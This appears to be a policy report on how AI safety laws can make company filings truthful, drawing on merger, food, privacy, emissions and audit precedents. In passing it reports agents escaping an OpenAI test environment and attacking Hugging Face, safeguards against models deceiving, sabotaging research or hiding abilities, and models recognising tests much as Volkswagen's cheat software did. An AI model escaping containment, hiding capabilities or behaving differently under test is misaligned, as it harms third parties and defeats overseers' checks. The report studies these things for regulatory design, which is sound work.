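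If penalties apply only to knowingly false statements, a company benefits from keeping its signer ignorant. For example, the engineers may know that training will take 145 days, while the chief technology officer sees only an old summary and unknowingly signs a false certificate. The company should therefore be liable for a false certificate if any responsible employee knew the facts. The officer should be personally liable for knowingly lying or for failing to make the checks that the certificate describes. An officer who reads the schedule and questions the engineers has met this duty, even if one of them lies convincingly.

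Heavier personal penalties might lead a careful engineer to refuse to sign, and the company may then promote someone who will sign anything. Limiting personal liability to lies and skipped checks reduces this danger, because a careful officer can avoid both.

### Orders to stop

A halt can cost more than a fine, and its cost rises with the commercial pressure to release. If each lost week costs Brackwell the same $9.6 million that an early week would earn, a four-week withdrawal order costs $38.4 million. That loss alone would deter the lie if the chance of such an order were above 25 percent. Halting a training run costs even more, since thirty days without its 100,000 chips would cost Larkfield $144 million at the rent assumed earlier.

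Under H.R. 9925, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to make a developer comply with its reporting duties. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

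A false filing would not by itself justify an emergency order, because a filing's accuracy does not show whether the model is dangerous. Larkfield, for example, might misstate its chip count while training a harmless model. An ordinary injunction is better, provided it ends as soon as the company files the correct facts. If officials could keep the model offline until they were satisfied that it was safe, the notification regime would become an approval regime for any company that had made a mistake. An injunction cannot recall a model once anyone can download its parameters, so if the company plans to release them publicly, the injunction has to come first.

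### Will heavy penalties make filings useless?

Critics of severe penalties argue that companies will respond by saying as little as possible. Larkfield's officer could certify that "L4 solved none of the 40 tasks" or that "L4 showed limited capability in some settings". The second sentence can hardly be false, so a cautious lawyer will prefer it, but an official can learn almost nothing from it. Companies might also warn of every possible danger in every report, which would make the serious warnings hard to find.

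This objection is strong against free-form reports, such as those SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. These laws ask for summaries of risk assessments without requiring any particular figure, so a vague summary may well comply. The objection is much weaker against a form that asks for a number, a date and an address, because an authority can reject an answer like "a substantial number of chips" as incomplete without proving intent.

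The penalty for lying should be clearly higher than the penalty for staying silent, and an evasive answer should count as silence. SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for publishing a false report as for failing to publish one. A company with an alarming test result therefore risks no larger fine by lying than by staying silent, and the authority is more likely to notice a missing report than a false one.

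Caution would still cost honest companies money. If Brackwell's lawyers delayed an accurate report by a week, the company would lose $9.6 million, almost ten times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. This is a reason to reserve the largest fines for knowing or reckless falsehoods, and to keep certified statements few and factual, so that a company can complete the form from existing records in an afternoon and has little need for a week of legal review.

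### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026, no fine for a false statement under any of these AI laws had become public. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the Commission had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The RAISE Act's penalties were to start on 1 January 2027, and H.R. 9925 was still a bill.

The closest case is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

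The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. By December, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

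The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These general laws give Bonta more options. SB 53 provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while the suit seeks an injunction as well as money. Under the unfair competition law, a statement likely to deceive the public can also be unlawful even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. The ordinary fine is only up to $2,500 per violation, but a statement that reached many customers may count as many violations.

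The suit also shows why the wording of a certificate matters. Lawyers can argue for years about whether oversight was "constant", but if an officer had certified that staff reviewed the agents' activity logs every four hours, the state could have checked that claim against the logs.

On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and named Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it. The unit was still hiring staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). More investigators should raise the chance of exposing a lie, but even certain exposure would not deter a company like Brackwell, whose gain from lying exceeds the maximum fine.

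## How outsiders can challenge a filing

Most of the AI laws now in force would not have required officials to act when Larkfield's technician reported the extra days of training. Under those laws the report would have been a tip, which can expose a lie only if officials choose to follow it up. A full challenge requires the authority to decide whether a filing is false, incomplete or missing, and to tell the challenger what it decided.

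### Designing the procedure

Legislators first have to decide who may challenge a filing, and the people best placed to know that one is false often risk the most by saying so.

| Outsider | Likely to know | Unlikely to know | Reason to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of the developer | Real training plans, test results, what the signing officer saw | Work in other teams | Career, shares, confidentiality agreements |
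| Cloud providers and landlords | Number of chips, dates, power use | What the chips computed, runs at other sites | Losing a very large customer |
| Competitors | What a similar model costs to train | Internal records | Few; they may challenge too often |
| Business customers | How the released model behaves | Anything before release | Dependence on the supplier |
| Campaign groups | Contradictions between published documents | Nearly everything unpublished | Legal costs |

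A rule that let only employees challenge a filing would exclude Larkfield's technician, who works for the landlord. It is simpler to let anyone challenge a filing and to screen challenges by their evidence, since a competitor with a selfish motive may still have a genuine invoice.

The rules must also set what challengers can see. If Larkfield's filing is secret, the technician knows that the chips ran for 145 days but not that the company declared 87. Publishing every filing would solve this but expose trade secrets. A sealed comparison would reveal less, because the technician states what happened and an official checks it against the confidential figure. The public would need to see only that a filing exists, who made it and when. The official should not reveal the declared number, either directly or through answers that would let a competitor find it by repeated guessing.

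A sensible standard of evidence is a specific fact that, if true, would make a particular statement in the filing false. The technician's report meets this standard, but a rival's complaint that Larkfield's model is "too good" for its declared compute does not, because Larkfield may have found a better training method. Requiring proof would be too strict, since the developer usually holds the logs needed to prove the case.

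The deadline for the developer's answer matters because the training run could end before the authority gets the evidence. Suppose the technician reports on day 88, when the declared period is over but the chips are still running. If Larkfield has ten business days to produce its logs, the authority has them by about day 102, with 43 days of training left. If the process takes three months, the run will end before the logs arrive.

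The authority is the obvious choice to decide a challenge, but it might quietly drop a case against a politically important company. It should therefore have to give written reasons for its decision, and the challenger should be able to ask a court to review a refusal to act.

The run should normally continue while the challenge is reviewed. At the rent assumed earlier, a ten-day stop would cost Larkfield $48 million, and if challenges stopped runs automatically, a competitor could cause that loss with a short letter. A brief hold is easier to justify when a company is about to publish a model's parameters.

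Finally, the law should deter abusive challenges. It could require challengers to sign their claims, as officers sign filings, and penalise those who knowingly lie. An authority could order anyone who repeatedly brings baseless claims to pay the costs. Penalising honest mistakes would mainly silence employees, who rarely have all the facts.

### The routes open in 2026

Europe has the most routes, but none of them is a general right to contest a filing.

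| Route | Who may use it | Can it contest a filing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU complaint under Article 89 | Companies that build on another company's model | Doubtful for compute notices; yes for some other duties |
| EU alert under Article 90 | The scientific panel | Yes, if a notice is missing |
| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | No; it passes on information |
| New York incident report | Anyone | No; it passes on information |
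| California whistleblower protection | Certain employees of the developer | No; it protects the person who passes on information |

Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives a right to complain to *downstream providers*, companies whose products contain somebody else's general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaint must be signed, give reasons and allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright, model evaluations and serious incidents. The page does not list Article 52, which contains the duty to notify the Commission of a very large model. But Article 89, as adopted in 2024, refers to any infringement of the Act, so a downstream provider could argue that the limit to Articles 53 to 55 is too narrow.

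There may also be an indirect way to challenge a false compute figure. Article 53 requires technical documentation that records training compute, so a provider that repeated the false figure there would commit a breach that the form does cover. But the provider prepares that part of the documentation for the authorities, and a downstream company has no right to read it.

These complainants also take a commercial risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused company can get access to it to defend itself. A small firm whose only product runs on Larkfield's model may prefer not to complain. Members of the public cannot use this channel. They can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55.

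The scientific panel can expose a missing notice by alerting the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Suppose a researcher works out that an unlisted model used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold, and persuades a member of the panel. The alert then needs the support of a majority of all the members, according to the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). With 60 experts on the panel, that means 31. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to act on it or close it.

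This route is much weaker when a developer has filed a notice with a false number in it. If Larkfield declared 3 × 10^26 FLOP and used 5 × 10^26, both figures are far above the threshold, so the panel would only be telling the Commission that Larkfield had to notify a model it has already notified. The panel could ask the Commission to demand documents from Larkfield if a third of the panel's members backed the request, but the AI Office may refuse.

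If an alert or complaint leads to a formal case, the accused provider has strong protections. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted file if they promise secrecy, which helps them test evidence that contains trade secrets. A downstream provider whose complaint started the case may comment before the Commission closes it. The Commission can also keep a model off the market before a case begins, but only if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, which a wrong chip count alone would not establish.

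The best channel for Larkfield's technician would be the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports about any violation of the Act from people professionally connected to a model provider, which probably includes a landlord's staff. Officials can ask the whistleblower follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning their identity. Whistleblowers should receive feedback, though not a ruling on the filing. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that this feedback should come within three months, or six in exceptional cases, and that EU law has protected whistleblowers against retaliation for such reports since 2 August 2026.

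New York's public reporting route covers safety incidents but not false disclosure statements. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a member of the public who reports a critical safety incident must give its date, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. DIGIT may pass reports to other authorities and will summarise them in an annual public report, according to WRFA. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, says only the Attorney General can enforce the RAISE Act, so private citizens cannot sue under it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final text omits whistleblower protections, so employees would have to rely on the state's general employment law.

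California protects whistleblowers better. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, explains that SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month. Covered employees are essentially those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs may fall outside that group, and the landlord's technician certainly does, although California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of workers. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine.

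### The Midas Project's allegation

A dispute in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, showed the limits of these routes. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and that its framework called for safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

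OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. The company accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

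The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By December 2026 no official finding on the allegation had become public. Because the group had only sent a tip, no one was obliged to give it a finding.

Even a full right of challenge would not easily have settled this dispute. The framework's meaning was open to interpretation, and whether the model was autonomous enough depended on tests that OpenAI itself considered indirect. The only fact an officer could have certified was which safeguards were in place on the release date. If an officer had signed a list of them, the Midas Project could have compared it with the framework, and an employee could have contradicted it.

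Campaign groups can also face legal demands as a result of their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI had earlier served subpoenas on both the Midas Project and Encode. The recipients said the company wanted their private communications about SB 53 and information about their funders, and called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Whichever account is right, a small group that expects to hand its correspondence to lawyers will hesitate to challenge a large company. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the authority to judge a challenge on its evidence, without asking who funded it.

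### Inspection on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains a far more powerful procedure. Under Article IX, any member state can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Blocking an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, the same number that Europe's scientific panel needs just to send an alert.

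The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can then use *managed access* to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or letting the inspectors pick a few rooms at random. If the request was abusive, the Council can consider making the requesting state bear some of the inspection's cost.

A similar visit to Larkfield's data centre could be quick. Inspectors could count the chips, read the power meters and copy the logs of when the chips ran, without seeing the model's parameters or training text. Larkfield would struggle to remove thousands of machines at such short notice, but it could still alter a log, so the inspectors would also want the electricity supplier's records.

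No state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1997 and at least 2025. Syria is strong evidence that the threat of inspection alone did not keep states honest. International investigators concluded that its forces used chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, yet members relied on special investigations instead of demanding a challenge inspection. A government that makes a formal accusation may have to reveal its intelligence sources, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand for inspection in return. An AI law can avoid some of these risks by letting the authority order the inspection in its own name, so that the technician who prompted it stays anonymous.

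### Suing on the government's behalf

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, someone who has defrauded it. People do use this procedure, called a *qui tam* suit. The person suing, known as the *relator*, files the complaint in secret and gives the government the evidence. The Justice Department then has at least 60 days, and often obtains more, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone. A defendant who loses must pay up to three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the relator usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money.

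Relators filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened 401 investigations of its own. Relators' cases, including older ones, produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion total in settlements and judgments.

Not all of that money has been collected. The TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, acknowledges in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen that is on appeal. In *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, the coalition stresses that $2.29 billion came from cases the government had declined to join. The Janssen case was one of these, so the judgment probably accounts for about 70 percent of that sum. Relators can win without the government's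 help, but one unusual year does not show that they often do.

Their right to sue is also being challenged in court. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled in the *Zafirov* case that relators exercise government power without a proper appointment. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit unanimously set that ruling aside on 1 September 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) describes. The court sent the case back for the judge to consider two other objections, based on the constitutional clauses that give the President executive power and require him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that similar disputes are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits.

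The Act would not cover most false AI filings, because it concerns money that someone wrongly took or withheld from the government. Larkfield's false statement about 87 days of training costs the Treasury nothing, unless perhaps the company used it to win a federal contract. Legislators would have to either create a new right to sue, which might face the same constitutional objections, or pay challengers a reward when the authority itself wins a case. The reward is legally safer because officials stay in control, but it gives challengers no remedy if officials refuse to act.

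Either approach needs large fines. If Brackwell paid the $1 million maximum under SB 53, a share of 15 to 30 percent would be $150,000 to $300,000, which may not compensate an engineer for a lost career in the industry. The same share of a $180 million federal fine would be $27 million to $54 million.

### Five false alarms for every lie

More challenges do not always mean better ones. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 filings, of which 2 percent are false, and challengers contest half of the false filings and 5 percent of the true ones. They will contest 10 of the 20 false filings and 49 of the 980 true ones, so only 10 of the 59 challenges, about one in six, will be right.

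In general, if *q* is the share of filings that are false, *s* the share of false filings that people contest and *f* the share of true filings that they contest, the share of challenges that are right is:

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Honest filings greatly outnumber false ones, so most challenges target honest filings even if outsiders rarely mistake one for a false filing. The table uses assumed rates throughout to show how different designs might change this result.

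| Design | Right challenges | Wrong challenges | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Screening that passes 90% of right and 20% of wrong challenges | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Secret filings: people contest 10% of false and 2% of true ones | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Bounty: people contest 80% of false and 15% of true ones | 16 | 147 | 10% |
| The same bounty with the same screening | 14 | 29 | 33% |

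Screening is worthwhile here because it removes about 39 wrong challenges and loses one right one. The official can do much of the screening through the sealed comparison, before anyone contacts the developer. If a challenger claims that Larkfield used 100,000 chips and the filing already lists 100,000, the official can close the case in minutes.

Secrecy works poorly because it hides false statements from the people who could recognise them. It reduces the number of wrong challenges, but it also prevents eight of the ten right ones. A bounty alone attracts speculators, but a bounty combined with screening produces more right challenges and fewer wrong ones than the original design. A legislature that wants to pay challengers should therefore set up the screening first.

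The harm from wrong challenges depends on what the authority does in response. There are 4.9 wrong challenges for each right one. If each costs a company $50,000 in staff time to find and send its logs, exposing one lie costs honest companies about $245,000. If each stops a run like Larkfield's for ten days, it costs them about $235 million. An authority can therefore reasonably ask for records on fairly weak evidence, but should require much stronger evidence before it sends inspectors or asks a court to halt a run. At the original rates, 50 filings a year would produce about three challenges in total, which one official could handle.

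If the regime works and only 0.5 percent of filings are false, the share of challenges that are correct falls to about one in 21. Critics would then call the procedure a nuisance, even though companies were at their most honest. But a low success rate could also mean that challengers are missing the false filings. The authority would have to check some unchallenged filings at random, perhaps through audits, to tell which explanation is right.

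A bounty can also reward delay. If the fine grows by $1 million a day and the relator receives 15 percent, an engineer who knows about a false report gains $150,000 for each day of silence. Legislators can prevent this by basing the reward on the fine owed when the engineer learned of the falsehood, and by reducing the reward if the engineer waited without good reason.

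## How self-certification has worked in other industries

The AI laws are too new to show how often companies would lie in a filing or get caught. Rules on mergers, food ingredients, personal data, car exhaust and factory pollution have a longer record. Under all of them, a company or an auditor it paid vouched for something that an authority or the public relied on. Several of these cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how common false statements usually are. But the different ways they went wrong help to explain when self-certification works.

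### Mergers and the KKR case

US merger notification is the existing system most similar to the regime described here. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, the parties to most deals above a certain value, about $134 million in 2026, must file a form with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. An officer certifies, normally under penalty of perjury, that the form is true and complete to the best of the officer's knowledge, apart from figures marked as reasonable estimates. The parties then usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by requesting more documents, but they must go to court to block the deal. Companies notified 3,152 deals in fiscal year 2022, and the agencies requested more documents on 47 of them, according to the agencies' annual report.

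Most of the form covers certifiable facts, such as who is buying what and for how much. It also requires analyses of competition that staff prepared for senior executives or the board. This requirement leaves more room for dispute because someone has to decide which documents count.

The penalty can exceed $50,000 a day. An incomplete form does not start the waiting period, so parties that complete a deal after filing one break the law every day until they correct the form. At $50,000 a day, a year's delay in correcting it would cost about $18 million. H.R. 9925 does not make clear whether a false report is one violation or a new one each day. A simple answer, modeled on the merger rule, would be to treat a false filing as no filing.

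In January 2025 the Justice Department sued KKR, one of the world's largest private equity firms, over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. It alleged that KKR altered documents for at least eight deals, left out required documents for at least ten, and filed nothing for at least two, one of them worth $6.9 billion. Some deals fell into more than one group. According to the complaint, in April 2021 a partner marked a passage on competition as needing revision "for HSR purposes", and a colleague deleted it before filing. National Law Review's *KKR Agrees to Historic $250 Million Penalty* adds that staff were told by email to withhold documents from KKR's own antitrust lawyers. If so, the people responsible for checking the filings may not have known they were incomplete.

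Merger filings are confidential, so competitors and customers could not have noticed the gaps. KKR identified many of the missing documents only after the department began to investigate. The department therefore relied on its power to demand internal records to find gaps that outsiders might have challenged in a more open regime.

KKR denied breaking the law. It described any omissions as "minor, unintentional and irrelevant", according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton. Law360's *United States Of America v. KKR & Co. Inc. et al* reports that a private equity trade group argued officials were inventing a duty to file "perfect" forms. This objection has some force against the claim that KKR left out documents, since reasonable lawyers can disagree about what belongs in a filing. It is much weaker against the claims that staff deleted a passage or failed to report a $6.9 billion purchase.

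No court ruled on these arguments, because KKR agreed in August 2026 to settle for $250 million. The maximum penalty was over $650 million, but the department gave KKR credit for settling and for a new compliance programme. The penalty is more than 20 times the previous record, according to Outlook Business' *KKR Agrees To $250 Mn Settlement With US DOJ*, but only about 1 percent of the value of the deals, which Claims Journal's *KKR to Pay $250 Million to Resolve DOJ Merger Filing Lawsuit* (2026) puts at $24.7 billion.

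KKR said outside law firms would reimburse the whole sum, so the penalty would have no financial impact on the company or its investors. *Judge Needs More Info On DOJ's $250M HSR Deal With KKR* (Perlman, 2026) reported on 2 December that the court had asked for more details of the settlement after that statement, so it was still awaiting approval more than five years after the partner's note. If the settlement goes through, the fine *F* in the deterrence condition will be close to zero for KKR. The law firms will have a strong reason to check their clients' documents, but an AI law should not let a developer pass on the fine for its own deliberate lie.

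Companies can also structure deals to avoid filing. According to the National Law Review, the FTC alleged that Edwards Lifesciences, a heart valve maker, paid $115 million for a smaller company's shares when the filing threshold was $119.5 million. Edwards invested another $25 million in the company at the same time, and the FTC counted enough of this toward the price to put the deal over the threshold. Edwards paid $12 million to settle. An AI developer could try the same thing by planning a run of 0.98 × 10^26 FLOP and calling the next stage of training a separate project.

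Thousands of companies file each year, and serious penalties are rare. The public record doesn't show whether this is because most filings are honest or because nobody has compared most of them with the companies' internal documents.

### Food companies that judge their own ingredients

American food law lets companies certify that their own ingredients meet an imprecise safety standard. Since 1958, a new food additive has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use, a status known as GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"). Legislators had ingredients like vinegar and flour in mind, but a company may decide for itself that a newly invented ingredient qualifies, and it need not tell the FDA.

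The FDA has invited voluntary notices since 1997 and had filed more than 1,200 by March 2025. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* reports that, as of 2011, at least 1,000 substances had entered the human food supply without any notice, and that the public had no access to their safety information. Without notification, an authority cannot even count the self-certified claims it might want to check.

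Companies also choose the people who make the judgement. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 voluntary notices filed between 1997 and 2012. The safety assessment was made by an employee of the manufacturer in 22 percent of the notices, by an employee of a consultancy hired by the manufacturer in 13 percent, and by a panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64 percent. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels. No assessment came from a standing panel chosen by a third party.

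The study does not prove that any of the ingredients were dangerous. An expert whom a manufacturer hires repeatedly may be honest and unusually well qualified. But the study covers only the ingredients that companies chose to show the FDA, and there is no comparable count for the rest.

One of the rest was tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. In 2022 about 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained it. The FDA did not establish that the flour was the cause, but it concluded in 2024 that tara flour did not qualify as generally recognised as safe.

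On 10 August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notice compulsory, with public comments due by 9 December. It would create a notification regime, since a company could sell an ingredient while officials reviewed its notice, which could take up to 360 days, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). During the first year, a company could file a shorter form for an ingredient already on the market, without initially sending its safety data.

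The sanction for failing to notify is weak. A company could keep selling the ingredient, though the FDA would be more likely to investigate it if the agency discovered that the ingredient existed. Lawyers also question whether the FDA has the legal power to require notices, and the agency long argued that a compulsory scheme would need too many staff, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026).

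Even so, the change would be useful because officials would have a list of ingredients, their uses and the companies responsible, and could start with the ingredients that look most doubtful. But the company would still decide whether its own product was safe, and a compulsory notice would not make that decision more reliable.

### False claims of Safe Harbor membership

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. From 2000, an American company could receive such data by joining Safe Harbor, a scheme run by the US Department of Commerce. To join, the company certified that it followed seven privacy principles, and it had to renew this certification every year. The department published the list of members online, so anyone could check whether a company belonged.

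Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), an audit by an Australian consultancy, went through the whole Safe Harbor list. It contained 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 were current members. The others included duplicates, companies that no longer existed and companies that had not renewed. Another 206 organisations, about one for every five genuine members, falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and many had done so for years.

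The genuine members often broke the rules too. Galexia tested them on only one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and complaints, and 348 passed. Many companies had no public privacy policy, or had one that did not mention the scheme. Another 209 organisations sent complaints to services that ordinary people could hardly afford. One service charged at least $120 an hour for at least four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a complaint cost at least $1,430 before a decision. The companies either did not disclose these costs or made the complainant share them.

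Private seals of approval did not solve the problem. Of the 206 false claimants, 36 were also accredited by a scheme that vouched for their Safe Harbor membership. Those schemes could have caught the false claims in minutes by checking the public list.

In 2009 the FTC obtained orders against six companies that had let their Safe Harbor membership lapse while still claiming to be members. Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* notes that all six had once been members in good standing, so neglect may explain some of the false claims better than fraud. The orders prohibited further false claims but imposed no fine. Galexia's director told a European Parliament committee that false claims had risen to 427 by 2013.

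The FTC brought about 40 Safe Harbor cases in fifteen years. Nearly all concerned false claims of membership, and only three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, concerned the privacy principles themselves. Enforcement therefore focused on membership, which was easiest to check, although breaching the principles could harm people more.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of US government surveillance, and struck down its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The current Data Privacy Framework began in 2023 and still relies on self-certification. Checking improved under Privacy Shield. The European Commission's 2019 review found that the Commerce Department was spot-checking 30 members a month and searching for false claims of membership, but the department did not search for false claims by companies that had never applied to join. An AI authority that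 checked only the filings it received would likewise miss companies that never filed.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen deceived the authorities for years, even though it was certifying a definite fact. Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must test its emissions in a laboratory, submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and receive a certificate. Although this system requires the EPA's approval, the agency relied largely on the manufacturer's own tests. The manufacturer also had to disclose any device that changed how the emission controls worked.

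From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with undisclosed software that detected when a car was undergoing the official emissions test. According to the EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software detected this from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. During the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

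The laboratory results were accurate, so an official who repeated the test would have got the same reassuring numbers. A similar problem can arise when an AI model recognises that it is being tested, though a model may do this without anyone having programmed it to.

Researchers exposed the discrepancy almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, knew that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected American models to do better because American limits were stricter, and hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure them. The engineers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides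 by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments or unusual roads were unlikely explanations.

The study cost less than $100,000, according to press accounts. Regulators needed another 16 months to get an explanation from Volkswagen. The company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators tested some of the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. After a year of questions had failed, regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and this threat to future sales led the company to admit the truth in September 2015.

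Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Settlements announced in 2016, mostly to buy back cars and compensate owners, were worth up to $14.7 billion more. US courts sentenced one engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years.

These sums total $19 billion. If, for illustration, cheating gained Volkswagen $1 billion, a chance of punishment above about 5 percent should have deterred it. The people responsible either thought discovery was very unlikely or never weighed the gain against the likely penalty. Either way, a larger fine would have changed little, whereas routine road tests would have made the software useless.

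### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These cases show that checks matter, but they cannot show what would have happened under different rules. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides that evidence. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm that they chose and paid. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

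Near the end of the experiment, independent engineers visited a sample of plants still under the old system, soon after the auditors had been there, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with only 19 percent in the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

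Honest audits were unprofitable because plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors had probably not taken all the samples. Officially, they could lose their licences for false reports, but the regulator hardly read the reports because it did not believe them.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

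The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent to around 5. Firms that audited both groups of plants at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Better auditors choosing to join the scheme would not explain this difference, so it is good evidence that the incentives changed behaviour.

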